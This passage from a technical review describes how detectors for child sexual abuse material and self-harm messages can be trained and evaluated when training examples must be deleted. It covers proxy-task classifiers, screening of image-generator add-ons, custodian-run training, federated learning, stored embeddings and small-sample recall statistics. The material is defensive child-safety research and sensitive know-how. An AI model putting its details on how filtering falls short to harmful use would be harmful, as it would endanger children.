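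On public photographs of eight types of room, the model was right 73.5% of the time. A police officer then labelled 374 real images from an internal collection, which showed six of the eight types. With five of these images of each room type as examples, accuracy was 63.4%. When the examples were public photographs instead, balanced accuracy, which weights each room type equally, was only 43.4%.

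The gap of 20 percentage points suggests that even a handful of real examples can help a lot. The police pointed out that bedrooms in public collections look as if they came from a magazine, which may partly explain the gap. A model trained on such pictures may do worst on images of poor or badly lit homes.

On RCPD, the same model compared each image with five abuse images and five others. Its recall of 91.0% was the highest in the table, but its overall accuracy on balanced samples was 65.4%, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless images. Room type is a useful clue among several, but it can't identify abuse by itself.

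Ernesto and colleagues combined more clues, using seven ready-made models to analyse each image for nudity, poses, objects, rooms, skin tone, and the apparent age and gender of the youngest visible person. The models produced 7,041 numbers per image, which the team compressed to 753. A small model of decision trees then learned from these numbers which images showed abuse. Only this last stage learned from CSAM, so it must stay with the police, but anyone may share the other parts.

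The paper's headline result is a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, the average of recall and the share of harmless images that the system correctly passed. The team measured this on the same images it used to choose the best of 127 possible combinations of models. The chosen combination scored 87.0% on separate test images, which is a fairer estimate.

The collection also makes the task easier than it would be on a platform, because it has only 286 pornographic images of adults. A system can therefore do well by finding nudity without learning to tell adults from children. Nudity features alone scored 90.5% on the images used for choosing, while age and gender features alone scored between 52% and 59%, close to guessing. In RCPD, only children up to 13 count as victims, so the scores also don't show how well these systems detect the abuse of teenagers, whose ages are the hardest to judge.

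The real examples used to train the last stage probably matter more than the choice of proxy tasks. When the team replaced all seven proxy-task models with DINO, a general-purpose image model, and trained the same kind of last stage, balanced accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.0%. Using separate tasks does let an investigator see whether nudity, a pose or a room led to a flag. It can also expose bias. The police officer who examined the results noticed that the nudity model placed girls in swimwear close to adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away.

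The system suits police searching a seized computer better than a platform checking uploads. Its scores imply a false positive rate of about 7.5%. At that rate, 10 million uploads would produce about 750,000 false alarms.

### File names and folders

Another approach is to classify files by their paths (their names and folders) instead of their images. Offenders often use a shared vocabulary when they name files, and the paths are not themselves illegal to hold. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers trained on 1,010,000 file paths from 55,312 storage devices. Project VIC International, a nonprofit that supports investigators, had collected and labelled the paths.

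The best classifier, a neural network that read each path one character at a time, reached 97% accuracy and 94% recall. The researchers put all the paths from each device in either the training set or the test set, so the network couldn't score well by recognising a device it had already seen. Recall stayed high when the researchers altered the paths as an offender might to avoid detection.

Of the 292,552 positive paths, only 33,901 were labeled CSAM. Another 250,724 were in a category for exploitative material and cases where the person's age was hard to judge, so the 94% mostly describes that category. On harmless paths from other sources, the false positive rate was between 0.5% and 1%. At that rate, a storage company with 10 million files would get 50,000 to 100,000 false alarms.

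The method suits developers who must delete their training images. Analysts need the image to label its file path, but they can keep the labelled path after destroying the image. Privacy law may still apply, since folder names can contain people's names. The method also fails when a phone names the file automatically or a platform renames it on upload, and offenders' vocabulary changes over time. It works best in combination with other signals, as in 4NSEEK.

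### How well software finds children

Proxy systems depend on child detectors, and until recently researchers had mostly tested those on clear photographs of faces. Kireev and colleagues built a harder test from 10,000 captioned web images of people. It includes drawings, statues and bodies with no visible face, because the law can apply to all of these. Two annotators found a child in 1,675 images and couldn't agree on 63.

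Amazon's commercial age estimator found 64.1% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. DeepSeek-V3, a language model given only the captions, found 45.9%. When an image counted as flagged if either method flagged it, the two together found 75.3% and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the others. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 81%. The actual figure was lower because the two methods tended to miss the same images, so developers should measure combined recall instead of calculating it from the separate rates.

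*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, December 2025) reports a larger comparison of more than 20 methods, tested on the same images and on 2,000 more from a collection related to LAION-5B.

| Method and test images | Children found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visual question-answering model, image only, first collection | 87.9% | 10.9% |
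| Similar model with captions and a word list, first collection | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| Amazon's estimator with DeepSeek-V3, second collection | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The method with the highest recall thus wrongly flagged more than a third of the pictures without children. It also needs captions, which private uploads often lack. If the image-only model were combined with a sexual-content model of 90% recall, and their misses were independent, the combined recall would be about 79%. Another team had reported 99.0% recall for a question-answering model, but Creţu and colleagues note that the team tested it only on pictures whose captions mentioned the children, and left out drawings. Newer models probably do better than any of these.

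An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so to prevent CSAM, child safety organisations recommend removing images of children from training collections that contain adult sexual content. A filter with 94% recall would leave millions of images of children in a collection of billions. Creţu and colleagues estimate that their chosen method missed about 519,000 such images in a collection of 34 million.

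*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) compares generators trained on filtered and unfiltered image collections. It uses pictures of a child wearing glasses as a lawful substitute for CSAM and counts the attempts needed to produce one. Filtering added up to about ten prompts, and people who can modify a model could remove even that protection. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the women in pictures of "mothers" look older.

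### Childhood photographs given with consent

Child detectors need many photographs of children, and developers have often collected them from the web without permission. Coelho and colleagues note that this conflicts with guidance from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which advises against collecting such images online without proper consent. Web collections also lose images over time. When Kireev and colleagues downloaded the collection their test images came from in September 2024, only about 68% of its 3.3 million pictures were still available.

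My Pictures Matter, launched in 2022 by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, instead asks adults to contribute ordinary photographs of themselves as children. The contributors are old enough to consent, and they can later withdraw. They also usually know how old they were in the picture, so the project can collect true ages rather than guesses from appearance. True ages are particularly valuable for photographs taken at 16 or 17.

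Adults' childhood photographs reflect the cameras, clothes and hairstyles of earlier years, and the volunteers may not represent the whole population. The photographs are harmless by design, so a model can learn from them to recognise children but not abuse. If a volunteer withdraws a photograph, it must be deleted, but losing one out of thousands does little damage.

### Finding image generators specialised for CSAM

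Offenders also adapt image generators to produce CSAM, then share the adaptations. These are usually LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change how a generator behaves. Most LoRAs are harmless and teach a generator an artistic style or a character. A platform that hosts them can't safely test a suspicious one by generating images.

The descriptions of text-to-image add-ons (LoRAs) don't help much in detecting the ones made for CSAM, because uploaders can write whatever they like. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 add-ons on a large hosting platform and found that only 21% came from a program that recorded training in detail.

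Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include staff at Thorn, developed a test that stops before any picture exists:

1. The software attaches the add-on to its generator and feeds in random noise, with no written prompt.
2. It records the generator's internal activity while the generator processes the noise, but never converts the result into an image.
3. It repeats this with fresh noise and averages the recordings.
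4. A simple classifier compares the average with those of add-ons whose purpose is known.

The team first trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, to check that the method responded to content rather than to training settings. Lawful material wasn't enough for CSAM, so the final classifier also learned from add-ons specialised for CSAM. The researchers accessed these through authorised organisations without handling the underlying images.

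In cross-validation, the classifier caught every CSAM add-on for three generators. Its measured false positive rate on ordinary add-ons was below 1% for two of the generators and about 4% for the third. Some of the adult add-ons it flagged may have been correct detections, since their full training data is unknown. But the three generators had only 18, 34 and 74 CSAM add-ons. At 95% confidence, true recall could be as low as 81% for the generator with 18 and 95% for the one with 74.

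Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used only lawful material and didn't run the generator at all. Their method analyses the numbers in the file. An add-on changes a layer of the generator by adding a matrix, Δ*W*, which in the simplest case has the form:

Δ*W* = γ *w* *a*ᵀ

Here *a* is the cue that activates the change, *w* is the direction in which the change pushes the generator's internal state, and γ is the strength of the change. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers *w* regardless of γ. Because *w* reflects what the add-on contributes to the picture, the researchers collected these directions from many layers and trained a simple classifier on them.

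Their main training collection had 957 add-ons, including 300 based on AI-generated faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group scores higher for that group than a non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The noise method scored 0.967 on the same task. The age classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons about unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

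However, the classifier detects children, not abuse, so it might not distinguish an add-on made for CSAM from one that a parent trained on family photographs. The researchers never tested it on add-ons made for CSAM. Pairing it with a detector of sexual add-ons would bring back the combined errors of proxy tasks. The pair could also miss an add-on that teaches only sexual content, if the generator can already draw children.

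The lawful approach may still become more important, because the harmful add-ons are themselves becoming illegal to possess. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, bans possessing image generators made or adapted to produce CSAM.

Either method would also produce false alarms that reviewers couldn't check by looking at what the add-ons produce. With 100,000 add-ons to screen, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 false alarms. In the UK, authorised testers may eventually be able to run a flagged add-on under the new testing defence. Elsewhere, a platform would have to decide from the score, the description and the uploader's history, or pass the file to the police.

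## Can a detector learn from examples that its developer never keeps?

Proxy tasks spare developers from handling CSAM, but the proxy systems with the highest recall on Brazil's police collection also used at least a few real images. Developers can get some of the benefit of real images without keeping them. They can send their code to a custodian, which trains the detector on its own computers and releases only the finished model or its scores. They can also compute something from each example while they lawfully hold it, such as a short list of numbers, and keep the result after destroying the example.

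If the developer sends its code to the custodian of the examples, future detectors can learn from the full examples for as long as the custodian keeps them. A record computed from the examples can remain after everyone has deleted them, but it contains less information, and a duty to delete the examples may also cover the record.

### Training on a hotline's server

In the Polish hotline study, Gutfeter and colleagues trained a model on images they couldn't see. Their design for detecting CSAM uses one model to estimate whether a picture shows a minor and another to classify whether it is sexually explicit. They built and tested only the second model and left age estimation to existing methods, so their results don't measure how well the complete system finds CSAM.

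Training on the hotline's images greatly improved accuracy. A model trained only on public photographs and adult pornography classified 70.99% of the hotline's carefully labelled images correctly, while calling every image explicit would have scored 64%. A model fine-tuned on such carefully labelled images scored 89.57%. Training first on everyday photographs and the hotline's 11,578 less fully labelled images raised accuracy to 90.18%. Adding adult pornography to that first stage made almost no difference, with accuracy at 90.17%.

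The team suspected that some labels were wrong but couldn't check them. It could examine false alarms only on legal pictures. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, the first version misclassified 1.6% of the images. These included photographs of people eating or holding something near their mouths, and close-ups of hands. After the team added more neutral photographs to the training data, the rate fell to 0.8%.

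The researchers had no such way to study the abuse images the model got wrong. The final model correctly classified about 73% of the images of sexual activity and 81% of those of sexual posing, and only the hotline's staff could look at the rest. Partly to make the model easier to interpret, the researchers also tried finding each person in a picture and classifying each one separately. This lowered accuracy slightly, to 89.27%, but it shows which person caused a flag.

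### Australia's Data Airlock

The Polish researchers had an arrangement with one hotline. Australia built a system that could make such access routine. Monash University's *Over-exposed* announced the Data Airlock in 2019 as a way for researchers around the world to develop and test models on Australian Federal Police data without seeing it. Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe how the first version worked:

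1. A researcher uploads the code for a model through a website. The code has to run in a standard software environment, so the police have only a small amount to check.
2. Police data scientists read the code, looking for anything that could smuggle images out, and sign it with a key they keep offline.
3. A secure computer verifies the signature, opens an isolated workspace and obtains one-time credentials for reading the encrypted images.
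4. When the job ends, the computer disconnects the images and destroys the workspace.
5. Police staff inspect the trained model, logs and graphs before the researcher receives them.

The last check is the weakest. A person can spot a stray picture in a results folder, but not one that malicious code has hidden in a model's parameters. The largest classifier that Gutfeter and colleagues trained is 208 megabytes, enough to hold about 4,000 pictures of 50 kilobytes each. The system's security therefore depends heavily on how carefully the police read the code. Rolan and colleagues also had to trust the researchers not to pass on the models, which were meant only for the police.

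The labels came from earlier criminal investigations, so nobody had to view the images again to label them. But the researchers found it hard to notice faulty labels or damaged files without seeing the data, and they recommended a formal way to report suspected errors to the police. Manual checks also slowed the work, and the computer ran only one job at a time.

The first version wasn't designed for several custodians or many outside teams, so it fell well short of the worldwide access in the announcement. In 2022 Rolan and colleagues were building a second version to connect several organisations.

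### How companies get access today

In the United States, police and hotlines are allowed to train on CSAM, but AI companies generally are not, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). Hotlines can give companies limited, secure access. Police can train detectors themselves but might lack the money or expertise.

Thorn relies on such partners. In Forensic Focus' *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*, Portnoff says that Thorn's classifier separates CSAM, adult pornography and harmless content. Thorn regularly retrains it on newly confirmed CSAM and on content it misclassified, including CSAM labeled as adult pornography. Some of the training data comes from reports to NCMEC. In *Introducing Safer Predict*, Thorn also credits NCMEC and other partners with supplying confirmed CSAM.

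In July, Thorn (2026) announced three more classifiers, for nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content, developed with support from a community run by INTERPOL. It is unclear from these accounts whether Thorn's code runs on its partners' computers or what the partners check before they release a model.

Google finds much of its material on its own services. Jasper (2022) explains in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that Google's AI flags new images that resemble confirmed CSAM, and that trained staff check each one before reporting it. The article doesn't describe how Google stores its training data.

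Other organisations can use Google's classifiers without holding the examples or the model. They send images to a service called the Content Safety API. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains that the service helps them decide what to review first. Jasper reported that partners had processed more than four billion images with it in 30 days. The API suits a small platform that has no lawful examples of its own, but the platform can't retrain the classifier when it misses something.

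### Federated learning

A developer may need examples from several custodians that can't send their collections to one another. In federated learning, a coordinator sends each custodian a copy of the same model. Each custodian trains its copy on its own examples and returns only the changed parameters. The coordinator combines the copies and repeats the process. The usual method takes a weighted average:

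*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the set of parameters from custodian *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total across all custodians.

This formula underweights rare examples. Suppose three custodians have 5,000, 4,000 and 60 examples. The third gets a weight of about 0.7%, even if it has the only examples from a particular country. Giving every custodian equal weight would preserve more of what the model learns from those 60 examples, but it would also give their quirks a third of the total weight.

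In *Federated Forensics*, Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of this problem. They divided eight families of malware among four imaginary police agencies in two regions. Only the two agencies in the first region had examples of two of the families, and the rules banned them from sharing what they learned from those examples with the other region.

When the agencies followed the rule by leaving the restricted families out of training, their model recognised none of those families. The researchers instead let each region keep its own model and stopped the restricted updates from crossing the border. The first region then blended the shared model equally with one trained on the restricted families, because a weighted average would have given the shared model more influence than the smaller one. The blended model recognised 93.0% of restricted items, compared with 97.4%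 when the agencies ignored the rule.

The second region still recognised none of the restricted families, which was the purpose of the restriction. For CSAM, a restriction like this would leave children in one country less protected because of a rule in another. The first region's agencies also did slightly better on the restricted families when they trained alone, so collaborating didn't help them with those families. Each of these agencies had 300 training examples per family, far more than a hotline may have for a rare kind of abuse.

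Custodians must also agree on what to label as harmful. The Brazilian police collection includes only children up to 13 as victims, so a model trained on it would learn to treat images of 16-year-olds as harmless even when another custodian labels them as abuse. Averaging the two custodians' models would make the age cutoff less clear. INHOPE, an association of hotlines, has worked with partners on a shared labelling scheme, and Thorn's new classifiers follow it.

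Information about examples can leave a custodian even when the examples themselves don't. A coordinator may be able to infer properties of a custodian's data from its updates, and Withanage and colleagues warn that a model can memorise rare examples and leak them when it is redistributed. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) combines federated learning with differential privacy to detect adults grooming children in online chats. As described earlier, differential privacy makes a detector less reliable on the rarest positive examples.

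Another proposal is to encrypt the computation. *FALCON* (2020) describes a system in which three companies, such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft, train a model together on data that none of them can read. Each company holds pieces that look random on their own. But if two of the three combined their pieces, they could rebuild an abuse image, so a court might treat the pieces as stored CSAM.

Withanage and colleagues reviewed earlier work on federated learning in digital forensics and found no study in which police had used it on real evidence. Federated learning could also help detect self-harm messages or weapons requests from business customers that have zero data retention, since each customer could train the detector on its own messages and return only an update. But someone at each customer would have to label the messages, and most customers would have no positive examples.

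### What can outlive an example

A developer who can't rely on a custodian may still be able to keep something derived from each example.

| Record | Use in retraining | Could someone partly rebuild the original? | Does a duty to delete cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | None | Sometimes, as a blurred thumbnail | Usually not for confirmed CSAM |
| Embedding | High, while the same base model is in use | Often, especially for short texts | Probably, if it relates to an identifiable person |
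| Class average | Moderate, but it loses rare types | Possibly, if it covers only one or two examples | Usually not, if it covers many people |
| Teacher's labels on lawful data | Moderate, but they repeat the teacher's mistakes | Very unlikely | Perhaps, if the teacher must be destroyed |

The EU regulation on scanning private messages allows providers to create hashes of confirmed CSAM, provided nobody can convert them back. That condition can be hard to meet. In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye trained a network that turned hashes from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, into blurry thumbnails.

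File paths can also remain after the images are deleted. Pereira and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same approach, without any images, to build classifiers for the search terms people use to look for CSAM.

#### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes to summarise an item. Similar items get similar lists. Gutfeter and colleagues used the distances between embeddings to find near-duplicates among images they couldn't see.

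Embeddings are the most useful of these records for retraining. The system of Ernesto and colleagues computes 753 numbers for each image. If the Brazilian police kept those numbers and the labels, they could retrain the system's last stage after deleting every image. They could also correct a label, but only if they already knew it was wrong, because an analyst can't tell from the numbers what an image shows.

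An embedding can reveal the text or image it was made from. In 2023 Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of 32-token texts word for word from their embeddings. That length is roughly 25 words, which is enough for a suicidal message. Other researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from the embeddings that face recognition systems use. A company that deletes a message but keeps its embedding may therefore still hold health data about the author, and an erasure request should normally cover both.

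For CSAM, the law is less clear. Kale and colleagues write that US companies may sometimes be allowed to extract embeddings from CSAM they detect and train on those embeddings. They cite Jasper's article, which doesn't mention embeddings. As with a detector's weights, legality may depend on whether anyone could turn a particular embedding back into an image. The EU's scanning rules contain a permission for hashes but no similar one for embeddings.

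#### Averages and totals

A developer can instead keep the average embedding of each class and assign a new item to the class with the nearest average. An average over hundreds of people reveals little about any one of them, but it also hides the variety within a class. If half of a detector's positive examples are open statements of despair and half are song lyrics used as a code, their average may lie between the two and resemble neither. A developer could store a separate average for each type, but if a type has only one example, its average is that example's embedding.

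Updating an average can expose the example removed. Suppose an average *m* covers *n* examples, and the developer deletes one and publishes the new average, *m*′. Anyone with both can calculate the deleted embedding:

*x* = *nm* − (*n* − 1)*m*′

Some simple classifiers can learn from totals without losing anything. Ridge regression, for example, finds a set of weights, *W*, that turns an embedding *x* into a prediction of its label *y*. It needs only two totals:

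*W* = (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹*C*, where *G* = Σ*xx*ᵀ and *C* = Σ*xy*

The constant λ keeps the weights from growing too large, and *I* is the identity matrix. The developer adds each new example to the totals and can then delete it. Subtracting an example later gives exactly the same weights as retraining without it. However, the developer needs the embedding to subtract the example, so it must apply an erasure request to the totals before the company deletes the message and its embedding. The removal is exact only for the final classifier. If the network that computes the embeddings also trained on the message, subtracting the example from the totals doesn't remove the message's influence on that network.

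#### A teacher's labels

The last option is to have the old detector, called the teacher, score a large collection of lawful items, then train a new detector to reproduce those scores. The scores contain more information than plain labels. If the teacher gives one beach photograph 0.30 and another 0.01, the new detector learns that the first looks more like abuse, although both are harmless.

In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's scores for handwritten digits, but left out every 3. The small model could learn what a 3 looks like only from the scores the larger model gave other digits for being a 3. After the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

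That correction used the test set, which contained real 3s. A developer who has deleted every positive example can't make it in the same way. Digits are also simple, and many others look a little like a 3. Lawful messages may rarely resemble a rare code for suicidal intent closely enough for a new model to learn the code from the teacher's scores on them.

The labelled collection contains nothing from the original examples, so a person's erasure request would rarely affect it. Using the collection would be riskier after an FTC order to destroy algorithms derived from certain data, because a new detector trained on the old one's scores could count as a derived algorithm.

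### When the underlying model is replaced

Stored embeddings and averages have a limited useful life because their numbers have meaning only within the network that produced them. The twelfth number might respond to beds in one network and to bright light in another. Even networks with the same design and training data usually arrange their numbers differently if they start from different random values. A classifier built for a new network would give nearly meaningless answers if a developer gave it the old embeddings.

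A developer who no longer has the original images can't compute new embeddings from them, but can try to translate the old ones. The developer runs the same lawful photographs through both networks and finds a formula that converts the old network's embeddings into the new network's. In 2025 Jha and colleagues even translated text embeddings between models without any text that both models had processed.

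Translation can't restore details that the old network didn't capture, and those details may be the reason for replacing it. Suppose the old network barely distinguished a 15-year-old from a 20-year-old, and the new one does. The old embeddings contain little information about that difference, so a detector can't learn it from the translated ones. A formula fitted to lawful photographs may also work badly on abuse images. The developer could avoid these problems by continuing to run the old network, but would then not benefit from better networks.

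### Adding new classes without old examples

Researchers on continual learning face almost the same problem. They train a model in stages, each with new classes, and in the strictest version they delete the old examples after every stage. An ordinary network then quickly loses the ability to recognise the old classes. Researchers have several main remedies for this.

One penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier classes. In elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, the model minimises:

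*L*(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here *L* is the error on the new data, θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the previous stage, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old classes depended on θᵢ. Increasing λ preserves more old knowledge but limits how much the detector can learn from the new data.

Another remedy, learning without forgetting, trains the new model to recognize the new classes while reproducing the old model's scores on the new images. Other methods store the average of each old class's features and estimate how far it has moved as the network changes. Goswami and colleagues did this in 2024 by slightly altering new images until the old network placed them near an old class's average, then measuring where the new network placed the same images. For a CSAM detector, the altered images would still look like the lawful images they came from.

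These methods still lose a lot of accuracy when the network starts without pretraining. On CIFAR-100, with ten new classes in each of ten stages, the method of Goswami and colleagues finished with about 46% accuracy. A similar network trained on all 100 classes together usually exceeds 70%.

Pretraining narrows the gap. In 2023 McDonnell and colleagues adapted a large pretrained network to the first group of classes, froze it, and then updated only totals like those used in ridge regression. The method reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about 94% for fine-tuning on all the classes together. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, toys and other unusual depictions, it reached about 78%, compared with about 87% for fine-tuning.

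A company with a strong pretrained language model could therefore probably train a detector to recognize new kinds of self-harm message without storing the old messages, with a modest loss of accuracy. The evidence is less encouraging for CSAM, because the pretrained networks in these experiments had already learned from many images of everyday objects like those in the tests. They would mostly lack that advantage with abuse images.

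The test collections also have hundreds of examples for most classes. A developer with 60 positive examples and embeddings of 768 numbers can measure how the examples vary in at most 59 independent directions. The stored summary therefore contains no information about variation in the other 709 or more directions, so the developer has to make assumptions about it.

### Dependence on custodians

If developers send their code to custodians, a few organisations decide who can build a CSAM detector and what it learns. NCMEC supplied training data to Thorn and helped OpenAI train its classifier, so a change in NCMEC's policy, funding or legal powers could delay new versions of both detectors. Custodians' collections also share gaps. Hotlines mostly receive what the public notices and reports, and the Polish collection shows very few boys. Companies that use models trained on the same reports may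 all miss the same victims.

Some custodians can't help even if they want to. The UK government bans training with its national database, which rules out one of the most obvious sources. A developer can depend less on any one custodian by arranging access to two or more, but each needs secure computers and staff who can check code, which small hotlines may not be able to afford.

Outsiders also have little basis for comparing the results. Kale and colleagues note that even organisations with access to CSAM have no public benchmark for their detectors. The secrecy that protects victims also makes it difficult for researchers to dispute a label, repeat an experiment or find out which children a detector overlooks. A custodian could let a second team run its own code on the same images, which would expose some errors without releasing anything illegal.

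The work also harms the people who do it. Kale and colleagues cite research on trauma among content moderators, police officers and data labellers. A detector can spare reviewers some of this harm by sorting images before anyone opens them, and labels from past investigations can be reused without anyone viewing the images again. Blurring images during review may also help.

Even with these measures, people still have to look at difficult cases. When the law changes or a detector keeps missing one kind of abuse, someone has to open the images and decide how to label them. Developers who send their code to a custodian avoid this work, but the custodian's analysts then have to do it for every developer who asks.

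## How can the loss be measured when the test examples must go too?

A developer who must delete positive training examples usually has to delete the positive test examples too. The detector may then get worse without anyone noticing.

A detector that has become worse can even score higher on the remaining test items. Suppose an evaluation set contains 40 suicidal messages, four of them in Portuguese. A detector catches three of the four Portuguese messages and 33 of the other 36, so its recall is 90%. The developer then has to delete every Portuguese example and retrains the detector. If the new version also catches 33 of the remaining 36, measured recall rises to 92%, even if the detector now misses nearly all Portuguese messages in live traffic.

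### How much a small test can show

Recall measured on a few dozen items is uncertain even before any deletion. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of positive test items, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a detector catches 36 of 40 positives, its true recall could be from about 77% to 96%. If it catches 9 of 10, the range is about 60% to 98%. Adding millions of harmless items to the test doesn't narrow either range.

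The formula assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 40 messages came from eight people who wrote five each, and the detector's results on one person's messages have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 messages would provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones (40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Developers should therefore count people as well as messages.

A perfect score also leaves room for misses. If a detector misses a share *m* of harmful items, the chance that it catches all *n* test items is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Catching 40 out of 40 is compatible with missing up to about 7.5% of harmful items, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 positives without a single miss. (A two-sided interval uses 3.7 instead of 3.)

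Comparing two detectors takes more examples still. If each is tested on its own sample, the number of positives needed per detector is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). For a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, the test needs about 200 positives for each detector, or 400 in all. With 40 each, it would detect the fall only about one time in four.

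### Testing both detectors on the same items

A developer can reduce these numbers by running both detectors on the same positives. Separate samples differ by chance, so one may contain more difficult messages than the other. A shared sample removes that difference, and only the items on which the detectors disagree affect the comparison.

The saving depends on how similar the two detectors' mistakes are. If the new detector misses everything the old one missed, plus another 10% of the items, about 76 shared positives are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. If it misses 12% that the old one caught and catches 2% that the old one missed, it takes about 108. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, it takes about 200, but the same 200 items can test both detectors.

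Many developers don't have even this much. Suppose the old detector caught 36 of 40 shared positives, and the new one misses four of those and catches none that the old one missed. Recall has fallen from 90% to 80%, but two equally good detectors would split four disagreements this unevenly one time in eight. With no gains, the new detector would have to lose six for the drop to be significant by the usual test.

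The new detector may still be unsafe even though the difference isn't significant. For a serious harm, the developer should decide on the largest acceptable loss and check whether the test can rule out anything worse. Whatever the significance test shows, someone should read the four lost messages before the deletion deadline, since they may all use the same slang or describe the same method.

### A protocol for the weeks before deletion

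The developer can get the most from the evaluation set while it still exists by taking these steps, where the law allows them:

1. Label each test item by subtype and by the person or source it came from, and remove any that nearly duplicate training items.
2. Decide how large a loss of recall would be unacceptable, both overall and for each important subtype.
3. Set the two detectors' thresholds so that they have the same false positive rate on recent harmless traffic.
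4. Run both detectors on every positive item and count how many both caught, only the old one caught, only the new one caught, and neither caught.
5. Report the counts for each subtype.
6. Save the results that the law allows, then delete the items on time.

The third step matters because any detector can raise its recall by flagging more examples. A new version with 92% recall may raise five times as many false alarms as an old one with 90%. If both are set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new version's recall might be only 80%.

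Harmless traffic is plentiful, so a developer can set the false-alarm rate fairly precisely. Among a million harmless messages, a rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, give or take 6%. However, reviewers first have to remove the real cases from the flagged messages. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 500 in a million ordinary messages are suicidal, and a detector with 90% recall would flag 450 of them.

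Reports should give subtype results as counts, because percentages don't show how few examples they are based on. Catching three of four Portuguese messages is a recall of 75%, but the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95%.

The developer can usually keep the totals from step four after the deletion, although a subtype with only one case could identify someone. Keeping a score for each item would be more useful, because the developer could later recalculate recall at a different threshold. But a score linked to a person's message is probably personal data. The EU's 2026 rules on scanning private messages, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), apply the same storage limits to personal data generated by a scan as to the message itself. A provider therefore can't keep such scores just to evaluate its detector.

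Saved scores also can't help evaluate a detector built later, because that detector never scored the deleted examples. If the law allows, the developer can keep the old detector and compare later versions with it on new traffic.

### Rehearsing the deletion

While the originals still exist, a developer can find out what a deletion would do by removing the examples from a copy of the training set and retraining the detector. Each trial should resemble a real deletion, such as removing everything from one gaming platform, every image of one victim, or everything older than a year. For comparison, the developer also retrains after removing the same number of positive examples at random.

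The crucial step is to test the retrained detector on items from the group whose training examples were deleted. In the Portuguese example, the developer would remove the Portuguese messages from training but keep the four Portuguese messages in the test. If the detector caught three of them before retraining and none afterward, the developer would have a warning of a loss that the ordinary test could not reveal.

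Training results vary by chance, so each rehearsal needs several runs. Suppose five runs on the full collection catch between 34 and 37 of 40 test items, and five runs without one platform's examples catch between 29 and 32. Those examples clearly matter to how well the detector does on these items. If the two ranges overlap heavily, the rehearsal hasn't shown a loss, although it may have been too small to detect one.

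Rotating which group is held out makes better use of scarce examples. A developer with 60 positives from 12 sources can train 12 detectors, each without one source, and test each on the source left out of its training. Every example is then used for testing once, and the combined result estimates recall on unfamiliar sources. If the developer repeats this at every retraining, it will already have an estimate of recall without a given source when it suddenly has to delete one.

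If a rehearsal shows a serious loss, the developer still has time to arrange access to a custodian's examples or have an expert describe the unusual cases. But a rehearsal is also a use of the data and needs a legal basis. It covers only the deletions that somebody thought to simulate, not new forms of harm that appear later.

### Tests run by a custodian

Once the test examples are deleted, the best replacement is an evaluation set that someone else can lawfully keep. For CSAM, a hotline or police force can test each new version of the detector on the same images, which most platforms can't do. The UK's new testing defence probably won't cover tests of ordinary upload scanners, because it is meant for systems that create images.

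A custodian's collection has its own gaps. For example, no one over 13 counts as a victim in the Brazilian police collection. A high score therefore shows that a detector recognises the abuse the custodian already knows about.

Custodians also supply training examples, so the same images, or different frames of the same video, could end up in both the training and test sets. Before anyone trains on the examples, the custodian should split them so that no victim or investigation appears in both sets.

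Repeated testing can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one version catches 39 or more of 40 positives is about 81%, and publishing that result would make the detector appear to have a recall of at least 97.5%. Custodians can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and saving a second set of images for a final test.

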